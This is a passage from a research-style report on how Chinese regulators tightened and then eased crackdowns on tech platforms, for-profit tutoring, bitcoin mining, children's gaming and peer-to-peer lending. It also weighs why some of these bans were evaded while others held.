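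Regulators offered reassurance before they acted. They resumed licensing video games in 2022, after a long freeze. In January 2023 they let Didi take on new customers, and the director of the banking regulator, Guo Shuqing, said that work to correct the financial operations of 14 platforms was "basically completed". Within two weeks in July 2023, regulators fined Ant, the planning commission publicized platform companies' investments in new technology, and the party and the government issued a joint plan to revive private business.

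A new dispute over video games that winter tested how far attitudes had changed. On 22 December 2023 the agency that licenses games published draft rules that would have banned daily login rewards and made companies limit players' spending. Tencent's shares fell by 12 percent that day and those of its rival NetEase by about a quarter, wiping nearly $80bn off their combined value. The next day the agency said it would study the objections and improve the draft, and two days after that it announced approvals for 105 new games. Early in January news outlets reported that the official responsible had lost his post, and by the end of the month the draft had disappeared from the agency's website.

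During the main campaign, officials watched share prices fall for about a year before softening their tone, but this time they took only a weekend. They may have learned from the earlier losses, but withdrawing a draft was also much easier than abandoning an investigation that the top leaders had approved.

More formal reassurance came later. KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda* reports that SAMR declared Alibaba's three-year "rectification" over on 30 August 2024. On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping met leading private entrepreneurs in Beijing, with Jack Ma in the audience, and encouraged them to be confident about the future. In April the national legislature passed the Private Economy Promotion Law, which took effect on 20 May. It promises private companies equal treatment and forbids officials to impose unlawful fees and fines on them.

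The law may well protect a factory owner from a city government that is short of money. It offers much less protection against the leadership, because the courts answer to the party. The leaders' promises are therefore hard to rely on, like those of the emperors in Ma and Rubin's model.

### Weak growth or a finished job?

In Zhang's models, policy swings and officials overshoot because leaders hear of problems late. To explain when officials turn back, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong, and loosen it when they feel vulnerable and need technology to produce growth. From 2017 until early 2025, technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together, so each phase of policy was fairly easy to predict.

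In 2021 China's economy grew by 8.4 percent and Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, so leaders thought the country could withstand a crackdown. In 2022 growth dropped to 3.1 percent, the second-lowest rate in at least forty years. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure. Confidence in China's technology also fell. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a month later the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot no Chinese company could match. Singer and Sheehan's main example of the loosening is the CAC's 2023 decision to soften its draft rules on generative AI.

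Their thesis is about AI policy, but the timing of the platform crackdown's retreat supports its claim about growth better than its claim about technology. Liu He made his first promise seven months before the chip controls and eight months before ChatGPT, when the war in Ukraine and new Covid outbreaks were already threatening the economy. A sense of falling behind in AI therefore cannot have started the retreat, though it may have helped sustain it.

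The beginning of the crackdown fits the thesis less well. Officials stopped Ant's listing in November 2020, and growth that year fell to 2.3 percent, the lowest since the reforms of the late 1970s. The economy was recovering by November, which supports the thesis somewhat. But Kwan thinks the slump itself prompted the government to take risks more seriously and treat security as a condition for development. If so, economic trouble can lead leaders to tighten control as well as loosen it, depending on what they think caused the trouble.

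Other observers think officials eased off because they had largely achieved their goals. Ruihan Huang argued in ChinaFile in May 2022 that the technology giants had corrected many of their predatory practices and that the campaign would have wound down even without a party congress that autumn. After the July 2023 fines, China Briefing likewise wrote in *China Signals Support for Platform Companies Amid Easing ‘Tech Crackdown’* that the crackdown appeared to have met its objectives of containing risk, protecting consumers and keeping the financial system stable. On this view, the easing was not much of a retreat. Creemers prefers to call the campaign a "rectification", meant to leave permanent rules behind.

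Angela Zhang argues in The Strategist that the crackdown had few, if any, positive outcomes, failed to encourage new companies and seems to have entrenched the existing ones. Rong and colleagues' results support her on new companies but are less informative about competition among the giants, which increased in some respects. Alibaba's exclusive deals had kept merchants off Pinduoduo, a shopping platform whose founder briefly became China's richest person in 2024. In September of that year, Alibaba announced that its shoppers could pay with Tencent's WeChat Pay, which removed one of the last big barriers between the two companies' services. Officials therefore achieved more of what they wanted from Alibaba than Zhang acknowledges, but they did not get the many small challengers that antitrust policy is supposed to produce.

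Weak growth probably determined when officials ended the campaign, but their original aims limited how much of it they were willing to give up. In his speeches, Liu softened the tone towards the whole industry while Ant and Didi were still waiting for their penalties and Alibaba was one year into its three years of compliance reports. This suggests that officials were responding to the economy, because if they had stopped when the work was finished, they would probably have closed each case as the company complied. The withdrawn gaming rules also fit this explanation, since the agency abandoned them before they could achieve anything. However, SAMR kept Alibaba under supervision until August 2024, through two years of economic disappointment, which fits the view that officials ended cases when the work was finished.

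Since early 2025, Singer and Sheehan's two drivers have pointed in opposite directions. The AI company DeepSeek restored the leaders' confidence in Chinese technology with a model that competed at the frontier, but the economy stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan admit that this makes policy harder to predict. It also makes their thesis harder to test, because the thesis could explain either tightening or loosening.

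Officials reassured companies about their profits while tightening control over people and knowledge they considered strategic, so their policy doesn't fit on a single scale from loose to tight. Xi met entrepreneurs within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough. Meanwhile, provincial authorities reportedly began screening investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's managers and told headhunters to leave its staff alone, and some employees handed in their passports.

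### What lasted

Officials restored the companies' permission to operate and grow. They allowed Didi's app to return and resumed licensing games. In November 2023, Alibaba retreated from a plan to split itself into six largely independent businesses. The split would have suited a government that wanted the company smaller.

The changes of ownership and control lasted. Ma did not regain the votes he lost at Ant. Around the time he lost them, regulators approved a cash injection into Ant's consumer finance unit that gave a company controlled by the Hangzhou city government 10 percent of the unit. Ant had still not listed at the end of 2025, five years after its first attempt. Didi's American shares moved from the New York exchange to the less regulated over-the-counter market and never returned. Zhang Yiming of ByteDance and Colin Huang of Pinduoduo also stepped back from running the companies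 they had founded, though neither had faced a case like Ant's.

Large platforms also became less willing to invest in other companies. Rong and colleagues list two examples from the months after the guidelines: Tencent cut its stake in JD.com from 17 to 2.3 percent in December 2021, and ByteDance closed its strategic investment department the following month. Both companies had used such investments to gain influence over other businesses, a practice the guidelines targeted. State money has since taken over much of the role of private venture capital.

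The new rules stayed as well. Laws on data security and personal information took effect in 2021, and the CAC now requires a data security review before any major company lists abroad. SAMR's antitrust division gained a higher rank and more staff. It is unclear how strictly officials will apply these rules. Graham Webster wrote in ChinaFile that the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 required reviews before companies could send certain data abroad, yet a survey of American companies in China five years later found none that had been through one. Webster still expects such rules to matter, because companies plan around them and regulators can enforce them whenever they choose.

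As of 2026, the platform companies are back in favour but under closer supervision than before 2020. Alibaba is an example of this bargain. One week after Xi's meeting in February 2025, it announced it would spend at least 380bn yuan (about $53bn) over three years on cloud computing and AI, fields the leadership had long wanted the internet companies to enter. Its shares recovered strongly that year but ended it at only about half their 2020 peak.

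Regulators still intervene often. Besides the summonses over price wars and train tickets, Beijing has adopted a labour plan for 200 million gig workers that urges platforms to explain their pricing algorithms and reform high commissions, according to a news digest published with Rong and colleagues' article. The digest also reports that Chinese regulators, citing export controls on technology, vetoed a $2bn deal for Meta, Facebook's American owner, to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. The veto forced Meta to reverse the purchase, whereas in 2021 the CAC moved against Didi only after its shares were trading in New York.

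## Did the ban on for-profit tutoring end tutoring?

Most platform companies eventually regained the right to operate as they had before the crackdown, but the tutoring companies, an industry worth about $100bn a year, lost that right. On 24 July 2021 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued their *Opinions on Further Easing the Burden of Homework and Off-campus Training* (2021), which took effect the same day. The policy is usually called "double reduction" because it limits both homework and tutoring.

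### What the policy demanded

China's leaders wanted less pressure on children, lower costs for families and, eventually, more births. *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15-year-olds in Shanghai did about 14 hours of homework a week in 2012, the most in any of 62 countries and regions. *Sleep patterns among middle school students* cites a 2019 survey in which Chinese teenagers slept less than seven hours a night. Kwan describes the policy as part of Xi Jinping's "common prosperity" programme, which aims to narrow the gap between rich and poor. Education, healthcare and housing had become so expensive that people called them the "new three big mountains", after the three enemies of the Communist revolution.

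The main terms applied to anyone who taught school subjects to children in grades 1 to 9, roughly ages 6 to 15:

- Existing companies had to become non-profit, and local governments could not license new ones.
- They could not teach at weekends, on public holidays or in school holidays, and weekday classes had to end by 8:30pm.
- They could not advertise, raise money on the stock market or collect more than three months' fees in advance.
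- Foreigners could not own any part of them, as the Australian Department of Education's *Double Reduction Plan* (2021) warned investors.

Schools could set no homework in grades 1 and 2, at most an hour a day in grades 3 to 6, and at most 90 minutes a day in grades 7 to 9. They also had to offer supervised activities after class.

Chinese governments had been trying to lighten pupils' workload since 1988 with little success, partly because the earlier orders were too vague for anyone to monitor. The tutoring ban gave inspectors numbers and dates to check, but it left art, music, sport and computing classes legal, along with most tutoring for grades 10 to 12. In March 2025 more than 6,000 institutions still tutored senior high school pupils, over 2,000 of them for profit.

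### What happened to the companies

The leading companies' shares lost about 60 percent in a day. New York-listed TAL Education stopped teaching school subjects to grades 1 to 9 in mainland China at the end of 2021, and its revenue fell by 76.8 percent in the following financial year. By June 2022 officials had eliminated 94 percent of subject-tutoring providers, according to education ministry figures cited in *A Short-Term Evaluation of Burden-Reduction Policies* (Wei, 2024). *The Chinese Double Reduction Policy* reports that closing cost one company nearly 20bn yuan (about $3bn), including severance pay and cancelled leases.

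Job advertisements in the sector fell by 89 percent within four months. In *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared cities with more and fewer school-age children, since a city with more children had a bigger tutoring market to lose. A city with 2 percent more children lost 2.2 percent more education job openings a month. Scaled up to the whole country, this implies more than 3 million lost openings in four months, a rough figure that counts advertisements that never appeared rather than people who lost their jobs. Huang, Liu and colleagues also estimate that the state lost at least 11bn yuan in value-added tax over 18 months. In *Tutoring's Five-Year Ledger of Life and Death*, Gong (2026) estimates that about a million workers left the industry.

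Arts and sports classes also shrank, although the policy encouraged them. Many entrepreneurs owned both academic and non-academic businesses, and when the academic one collapsed, the other often did too. These losses roughly doubled the damage to the sector.

### How New Oriental and TAL changed their business

New Oriental, the other giant of the industry, had earned more than half its revenue from tutoring schoolchildren. It replaced this revenue with several businesses, the most famous being East Buy, a shopping channel that sells food and household goods through live video. East Buy's revenue fell in the 2025 financial year, according to headlines collected on DoNews' *New Oriental* page, and it cut staff. Adult education brings in steadier money, and Huxiu's *Five Years of Double Reduction* (2026) finds that New Oriental's cash flow now depends on courses for postgraduate entrance, civil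 service and professional exams. The company's non-academic classes for children also drew 530,000 pupils in one quarter of 2025.

TAL moved into enrichment classes in subjects such as coding, science experiments and "innovative thinking", and into tablets that set and mark exercises. Caixin's *From Cram Schools to Smart Tablets, AI Fuels China's New Edtech Boom* (2026) reports that consumer sales of such devices rose from 25bn yuan in 2020 to 51bn in 2023. TAL still loses money on its devices, and by early 2026 a rival's device sales were falling fast.

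New Oriental's revenue rose from $4.3bn in the year to May 2021 to $5.7bn in the year to May 2026, and its profit rose from $334m to $475m. TAL made a profit of over $500m in its latest year, though on much lower revenue than before the ban. Investors remain wary of both companies. TAL is worth about a tenth of its $58bn peak, and New Oriental's value fell from eight times its annual revenue at its peak to 1.7 times in August 2026. Part of that fall must reflect the new businesses' lower margins and slower growth, but shareholders have also learned that the state can abolish a company's main product over a weekend.

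Of the 15 tutoring companies that Huxiu followed, nine found a new business that worked, three were still struggling and three had closed or gone bankrupt. The ban was fairly successful at redirecting these companies, although a lot of the money and talent moved from one kind of exam preparation to another.

### Did fewer children have tutors?

The longest data series comes from Wei, a researcher at Peking University whose institute surveyed between 22,000 and 40,000 households in each of four rounds. The third round happened to span the ban, with some families interviewed in the summer of 2021, just before it took effect, and the rest a year later. The last column below is average spending divided by the share of pupils with a tutor, a rough cost per tutored child.

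| Survey | Pupils with subject tutoring | Average spending, all pupils (yuan a year) | Implied spending per tutored pupil (yuan a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 38.0% | 2,256 | 5,900 |
| 2019 | 24.3% | 2,022 | 8,300 |
| 2021, before the ban | 24.3% | 2,454 | 10,100 |
| 2022 | 17.4% | 1,508 | 8,700 |
| 2023 | 13.7% | 1,625 | 11,900 |

More than half of the fall came before double reduction, following a milder campaign against tutoring companies that began in 2018 and lasted a year and a half. Wei estimates that the 2021 policy itself lowered the share of pupils with tutors by 6 to 8 percentage points, depending on the method. Lockdowns in 2022 may explain some of this, but participation fell further in the 2023 survey. *The Impact of the "Double Reduction" Policy on the Participation and Expenditure* (Pang, Xue and Xiao, 2024) also found in a national sample that tutoring and spending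 on it declined, both in term time and in the holidays.

Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In late 2023 they surveyed 10,120 mothers online and asked them to recall their children's tutoring in each year since 2019. To measure how strictly each city enforced the policy, they counted official documents and news articles that mentioned inspections, undercover visits, blacklists, violations or public naming of offenders. They then compared how each child's tutoring changed over time in stricter and laxer cities. Children in stricter cities became 2 to 6.6 percentage points more likely to have tutoring than those in the laxest ones, and their families spent 18 to 62 percent more. Most of the increase was in individual lessons. Liu and colleagues think visible enforcement made parents anxious. The effect was smaller where enforcement was most intense, perhaps because inspectors there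 had begun to reduce the supply of tutors.

One weakness of this measure is that newspapers probably report more violations where there is more illegal tutoring to find. In that case, the tutoring would explain the articles rather than the other way round. Families in strict and lax cities had followed similar trends in 2019 and 2020, which eases this concern somewhat. But since every city was under the ban, comparing cities cannot show how the ban affected the country as a whole. Wei's survey is better suited to that question because it uses interviews with families from before and after the ban, instead of relying on mothers to remember four years back. Most likely, fewer children have subject tutors than before, and the families who kept their tutors pay more.

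Liu and colleagues also looked at the number of tutoring institutions on Gaode, a popular map app, and found little decline, which seems to contradict the official cut of more than 90 percent. A plausible explanation is that a provider that gives up its licence to teach maths and reopens as an arts centre disappears from the ministry's count but stays on the map.

### Who gained and who lost

In all three studies, the ban did not reduce the richest families' use of tutors. In Wei's data, only families between the 60th and 80th percentiles of income cut back significantly. Pang and colleagues found that families of low and middle social status cut back, and argue that the policy met its goal because these families saved money. Liu and colleagues see the same gap between richer and poorer families as the policy's main failure. In their survey, the poorest quarter of families did not buy more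 tutoring in stricter cities, and their children fell in the class rankings. Parents in these families spent more time helping with schoolwork and more of the mothers took jobs, but this did not make up the difference.

A year after the ban, the average fee at the remaining legal institutions had dropped by 40 percent. But these institutions could not teach at weekends or in the holidays, when pupils have the most time. Wei cites survey research which found that much of the unmet demand went underground, where prices rose.

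Children's mental health improved slightly. Ding, Lei and colleagues found in *When the Load Lightens* that scores for depressive symptoms fell by 0.079 standard deviations and the share of adolescents above the threshold for diagnosis fell by 2.2 percentage points. Those under the most pressure before the reform benefited most. The policy also cut homework, so these gains do not show that losing a tutor made children happier.

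### The underground market

In July 2026, reporters posing as parents visited tutoring centres in Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong province. At one, the primary school timetable listed "eloquence appreciation", "inquiry thinking" and "drama and speech". A staff member confirmed that these were Chinese, maths and English, and said the centre was no longer allowed to display the subjects' names. Sandpaper-like film covered the classroom windows. *Dongguan Institutions Openly Run Subject Summer Classes* (Zeng, 2026) reports that the centre's licence was for coding, calligraphy and art.

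Lessons in Dongguan cost 130 to 280 yuan each, well above the official limits. A summer of lessons in several subjects could easily cost more than 10,000 yuan (about $1,500). Zeng's companion report, *Disorder in Dongguan's Summer Subject Tutoring* (2026), describes a whole apartment block that one business had converted into dormitories for pupils from other towns, with a canteen and wardens.

Smaller operators hide their tutoring more thoroughly. For *Non-Subject Institutions Cross the Line*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) visited more than 40 providers in nearby Huizhou. A "childcare centre" in a flat inside a gated estate had no beds and offered ten two-hour private lessons for 2,400 yuan. A "consultancy" for university applications ran maths, physics and English classes from 8am to 10pm. An arts centre was more open, and used posters to advertise how many pupils it had got into the city's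 best high schools.

City governments police this market mainly in the summer. Changsha's education bureau announced 42 violations for the last 12 days of July 2026, after 73 earlier in the holiday. Changsha Education's *42 Cases!* (2026) classes 26 of the 42 as disguised subject tutoring. Residents can report a centre by scanning a code. Jiangxi Daily's *Tutoring Institutions and Individuals Named* (2026) describes officials in Jiangxi province searching housing estates and shops in the evenings with fire and market inspectors. Inspectors in Henan province usually order operators to close and refund the fees, and add them to a list for repeat visits.

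These numbers are a better measure of the inspectors' effort than of the market's size. Officials depend heavily on tips, and the people who know most about an illegal class are the parents paying for it. In Dongguan, the education bureau punished seven providers only after the reporters alerted it to them, though several had been operating under their own signs.

Even an inspector in the room can find it hard to tell New Oriental's new business from its banned one. In July 2026 officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan, entered a New Oriental site and found a teacher explaining the volume of a cone. Staff said that the children were working on the company's learning devices and that the teacher was only answering questions about the exercises. Yang (2026) reports in *New Oriental Site in Zhengzhou Told to Send Pupils Home* that someone in a classroom had switched off the light and locked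 the door when the inspectors knocked. The officials called the parents to collect their children, but said they would have to establish whether this counted as tutoring.

### How the ban softened

Local officials loosened the ban before Beijing did. They took it very seriously at first, but by 2023 some had become less vigilant, and in early 2024 the education ministry had to issue a notice calling for stricter enforcement. CFi.CN's *The Tutoring Industry's Recovery Materializes* (2026), which summarizes brokers' research, reports that since 2025 the rules have been clear and the leading companies have made subject tutoring their main business again. TAL's revenue in its latest quarter was 31.9 percent higher than a year earlier. Brokers have an interest in being optimistic about shares, but the companies' results support what they say about growth.

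The main prohibitions were still in force in the summer of 2026, so the policy has softened in practice but has not been repealed. Large companies can grow by teaching senior high school pupils, whom the policy barely covers, and by selling enrichment classes and devices to younger ones. Enforcement has also become predictable. For example, Zhengzhou's published schedule for its 2026 campaign set aside June for finding offenders and July and August for punishing them, with routine supervision from September, after the school holidays.

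### Why parents kept paying

Beijing could destroy the listed companies quickly because they depended on things officials controlled, such as licences, advertising and access to investors. A retired teacher who tutors in a spare room needs none of these. Closing the companies also didn't change parents' reasons for hiring them. Caixin's *Policies to Level Education Playing Field Backfire, Study Finds* (2024) cites a 2022 survey in which nearly 90 percent of parents said they would not give up academic tutoring for their children. A mother in Dongguan who paid over 5,000 yuan for one summer of tutoring told Zeng that if everyone else sent their children and she did not, hers would fall behind.

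Her reasoning is sound as long as schools rank pupils against each other. *What happens when you restrict tutoring, but the competition remains?* (Pedro, 2026) discusses a research review by Yu Zhu and Vít Šťastný, who also conclude that the competition outlasted the tutoring companies. The government is partly responsible for that competition, because since 2019 each region has had to set the share of 15-year-olds who may go on to academic high schools, and the rest go to vocational ones. Children have to do better than others to get an academic place, so when one family buys extra lessons, other families have a reason to buy them too.

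The brokers expect the government to add places at academic high schools, which would ease that competition. They think this would help the tutoring companies, because more pupils would be in the grades where for-profit tutoring is still legal.

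## Can a ban hold when the activity can hide or move?

Tutoring survived China's ban in spare rooms and arts centres because small operators needed little that officials controlled. Three other Chinese bans varied in how easy they were to evade. Cryptocurrency miners could hide their machines or ship them abroad, and children could get round gaming limits by borrowing an adult's account, but peer-to-peer lenders had almost no way to escape.

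### Cryptocurrency mining

Computers around the world, rather than a central bank, keep the accounts of Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency. Their owners, called miners, compete to add the next batch of transactions by having their machines guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new bitcoins. The more guesses a miner's machines make each second (their "hashrate"), the more the miner can expect to earn. Miners therefore fill warehouses with specialized chips, as AI companies do, and look for the cheapest electricity. They measure hashrate in exahashes per second (EH/s), each a quintillion guesses a second.

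China's government cracked down on mining in May and June 2021. In the table below, figures up to January 2022 come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, and later figures come from Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor.

| Date | China's estimated share of world Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021, just before the ban | 46% |
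| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 11.7% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% |

China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban, as Rauchs (2021) pointed out in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*. The drop to zero and the sudden rebound are harder to interpret because they depend on how the Cambridge researchers locate miners.

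Most miners join pools, which combine many people's machines and split the winnings. A pool can see the internet address of every miner that connects to it. Up to four pools gave the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance their totals for each country. These pools covered 32 to 38 percent of the world's hashrate, and the researchers assumed the rest of the network was distributed the same way. Most of the pools had once been headquartered in China, so the early estimates may have overstated China's share.

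A miner in Sichuan can also appear to be in Ireland by connecting through a server there. In August 2021 Ireland and Germany together appeared to have 9 percent of the world's mining, but *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) found little or no evidence of growing activity in either country. The detour costs money, because it delays the miner's messages and a rival's answer may reach the network first. Miners therefore normally use nearby servers unless they have a reason to hide.

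The shutdown was real. The network's total hashrate fell by 38 percent in June 2021, roughly China's share before the ban. Analysts estimate that total from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, so miners cannot distort it by faking their location.

But the reported zero was almost certainly too low. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) argues that nobody could have found or built enough hidden sites for China's share to jump from zero to 22 percent in a month. More likely, many miners had kept running by connecting through foreign servers, then grew confident enough to use local ones. The published figures support this, since China's reported hashrate rose by about 30 EH/s in September while the whole network grew by only about 16. Other countries' totals fell by the remaining 14, probably because pools had been counting Chinese machines as foreign. If so,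 roughly a tenth of the world's mining was still in China in August.

The Cambridge map ends in January 2022. The University of Cambridge has since surveyed mining companies instead, and its 2025 survey of 49 firms found that the United States had 75.4 percent of reported activity. Companies that mine illegally in China have little reason to respond, so the survey cannot measure China's share. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes a different method, which combines pool data with data on sales of mining machines and use of their control software. Part of the drop from 21 to 14 percent may reflect this change of method.

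Although China's share of mining has fallen, miners there now do more computing illegally than the country's entire legal industry did before the ban. In early 2021 the whole network ran at about 150 EH/s, and China's 46 percent share came to roughly 70 EH/s. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, puts China at 115 EH/s in the third quarter of 2026, out of about 940. Power use in China's mines has probably grown much less, if at all, because newer machines make many more guesses with the same electricity.

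### Which miners moved and which hid

Fourteen of the world's largest crypto mining companies moved more than two million machines out of China, according to a Financial Times count cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's Crypto Miners Sent Rigs to US, Canada, Russia*. The newspaper could trace only some of the machines to a country. Of those it traced, 205,000 went to Russia, 87,849 to Kazakhstan and 87,200 to the United States, according to Notebookcheck.

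Some of the Bitcoin mining machines that left China moved twice. Kazakhstan's share of world Bitcoin mining more than doubled between April and August 2021, to 18 percent, and then the country ran short of electricity. Forkast reported that BitFuFu, which had shipped 80,000 machines there from China, announced that it would relocate servers to North America.

Many miners were already used to moving. Each year they took their machines from Xinjiang, in the far northwest, to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower is cheap, and later took them back. Over the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 percent, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1 to 9.6 percent.

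Miners who stayed in China split their machines among small, scattered sites and used electricity from outside the public grid. Miners told CNBC that they had switched off their machines and waited for the situation to settle. Some hid their operations in state-owned institutions. In Jiangsu province, the communications regulator found that 21 percent of the internet addresses involved in mining belonged to such institutions.

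A large farm tied to one power station could not hide like this. Caixin (2021) reported on a miner named Ye, whose business partner had arranged for a farm in Sichuan to run on power from a state-owned hydropower plant. When the ban came, Ye had to shut down the whole site, which had 2,000 giant fans.

Much of the hidden mining now seems to be in Xinjiang, which covers a sixth of China and produces more electricity than it can send elsewhere. Wang, a miner there, told Reuters in 2025 that new mines were under construction. Brokers and distributors shipped batches of machines to the region throughout that year, according to industry sources in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025).

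In December 2025, officials sent inspectors to investigate Bitcoin miners in Xinjiang who had promoted their sites on social media. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, relayed industry estimates that about 100 EH/s of mining capacity had then gone offline. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) compared this with data from the mining pools and found that within days the major pools were only about 20 EH/s below their earlier total. The steepest falls were in North American pools, because miners there had cut their power use during a cold snap that same week. Some Xinjiang miners may have switched off while the inspectors were nearby and then quietly started again.

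Philpot's update for the first quarter of 2026 also shows a loss of 20 EH/s, from 145 to 125. He attributes China's further decline since then to continuing enforcement in Xinjiang, but Bitcoin's price alone could explain it. The price had roughly halved from its October 2025 high, and miners everywhere were switching off older machines. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, China's hashrate fell about 4 percent, while the US hashrate fell 8 percent, although mining is legal there.

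### Limits on children's gaming

From 1 November 2019, Chinese rules limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10pm and 8am. Game companies had to check players' ages and enforce the limits. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) tested the rule with playtime records from Unity, a company whose software many developers use to build games. The records covered seven billion hours of play, 2.4 billion player profiles and more than a million games in China, over the 11 weeks before and after the rule took effect.

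The researchers counted play as heavy if a profile was active for more than four hours a day on six days of a week. The share of profiles playing heavily rose from 0.77 to 0.88 percent after the rule, making the odds of heavy play 1.14 times as high. The researchers had decided in advance to treat only a doubling as meaningful, and Russia, Poland, Sweden and several other countries had larger increases over the same weeks. When the researchers followed 10,000 individual profiles through the period, they also found no reduction.

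A serious weakness of the study is that its records don't include players' ages. Tencent reported that minors accounted for only 6.4 percent of playtime on its Chinese games in September 2020. If the share was similar in the Unity games, stopping every child from playing would have cut total playtime by only about 6 percent. Average playtime rose by 7 percent, and heavy play varied by more than that from week to week, so the rule could have worked perfectly without leaving a clear trace. Tencent's figure dates from after the rule took effect, so children may have accounted for more playtime before it, but they would have had to make up about half of all heavy players for their disappearance to halve the rate of heavy play.

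Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that adults' play could be masking a fall in children's play, but still think an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation. The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody outside the companies can tell from these records whether children played less.

In September 2021 the government tightened the limit to one hour, from 8pm to 9pm, on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. The researchers repeated their analysis around that date and found that the share of heavy play rose from 0.44 to 0.59 percent and average weekly playtime from 1.29 to 1.51 hours. The new limit began as the school summer holidays ended, when children would be expected to play less anyway. Playtime still rose, which suggests that the records mostly reflect adults, so this test is no better than the first.

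Children can also play on a parent's or grandparent's account, but how common this is cannot be determined from the 2019 figures. That year, hours on existing adult accounts rose and there was no rush to open new ones, with weekly installations falling from 127 million to 119 million after the rule. Widespread borrowing would produce this pattern, but so would adults playing more, as they did in many other countries.

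Compliance probably varies among companies too. Tencent has the staff to check identities and knows that regulators are watching it. The games in the Unity records plausibly come from tens of thousands of developers, many of them tiny, and children Tencent turns away may play those games instead.

### The end of peer-to-peer lending

Peer-to-peer lending websites match savers with strangers who want to borrow. At the industry's peak, Chinese platforms had issued more than $150bn in loans from 50 million investors, according to Caixin's *China’s 4-Year Crackdown Leaves Just Three P2P Lenders Standing* (2020). Officials counted about 5,000 platforms at the peak, while Asia Times puts the number at 5,970.

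The campaign against the lending platforms was slow. Regulators closed Ezubao, one of the leading platforms, in late 2015, and more than 2,000 others failed over the next four years. Police often targeted the owners themselves. Caixin (2019) reported that in November 2019 Beijing police detained one platform's controlling shareholder and dozens of employees, and that the platform's business stopped.

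By then only 427 platforms were left. A government notice that month gave them two years to become small-loan companies, with up to two more for those that managed large amounts of longer-term lending, according to the South China Morning Post's *P2P*. But China Banking News counted only 29 platforms at the end of June 2020 and three at the start of November. Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020) reported that none remained by mid-November.

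The zero comes from the regulator that ran the campaign, and some illegal private lending surely continued, but the figure is more believable than the zero for mining. A lending website must attract savers and borrowers who have never heard of it, move their money through bank or payment accounts, and pursue people who don't repay. It can hardly do this in secret, and moving abroad wouldn't help much when its customers and their debts are in China.

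Platform failures and frauds had also scared savers away, and by November 2020 the number of borrowers and the amount of lending had fallen for 28 months in a row. People who still wanted small loans had legal alternatives, such as Ant.

The ban held, but in August 2020 investors in P2P lending platforms were still owed more than 800bn yuan (about $120bn). Police had recovered a tenth of that by February 2021, according to Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021).

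### What makes an activity hard to ban

The mining ban took effect within weeks but began to fail within months, whereas the slow campaign against peer-to-peer lending eliminated the industry. Several differences between the two activities help explain this.

| | Cryptocurrency mining | Children's gaming | Peer-to-peer lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Large farms before the ban, many small sites after it | Millions of phones and computers | About 5,000 platforms at the peak |
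| Visibility | Low at small or remote sites | Companies can see the account but not who is using it | High |
| Choke points | Power supply and machine sales, both only partly effective | Large game companies | Websites, payment accounts and known owners |
| Mobility | High | Children can switch accounts or games | Low |
| Demand after the ban | Strong and worldwide | Strong | Already shrinking |

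Peer-to-peer lending was the easier target in nearly every row of the table, so we can't tell from its end which feature mattered most. Comparing operators within a single industry helps, because they face the same demand. In mining, large operations such as Ye's farm had to stop while smaller ones carried on, and the same happened in tutoring. The smaller operators seem to have survived because they were less visible and depended less on things officials control.

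How visible a business is depends partly on whether it needs customers. Bitcoin's network automatically pays whoever solves the puzzle, wherever the machine is, so a miner never has to advertise. The Xinjiang miners who promoted their sites on social media seem to have attracted the inspectors by doing so.

Officials got rid of thousands of lending platforms, so a ban can hold even when there are many sites to close. The number of sites can also change during a ban. Closing platforms left fewer for officials to watch, while closing large mines encouraged the remaining miners to scatter.

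A choke point works only if operators can't get around it. Grid companies can spot a warehouse that uses as much electricity as a small town, but not one that buys power directly from a remote dam. Cutting off the supply of new machines might have done more lasting damage, because old ones eventually cost more to run than they earn. But machines were still reaching Xinjiang four years after the ban.

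Whether a ban fails when the activity moves abroad depends on the ban's purpose. Beijing drove many of the largest Bitcoin miners out of China, which was a success if its main aim was to stop them using Chinese electricity. But the worldwide network had almost fully recovered by the end of 2021. If a danger crosses borders, as many people fear frontier AI's would, pushing the work abroad would achieve little.

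AI companies would probably have a harder time scattering their machines than Bitcoin miners. Mining computers can run in basic buildings and shut down whenever power becomes expensive. AI servers generally need better networks and cooling, a more reliable power supply and far more money, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026).

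## Why do local governments ignore or distort orders from the centre?

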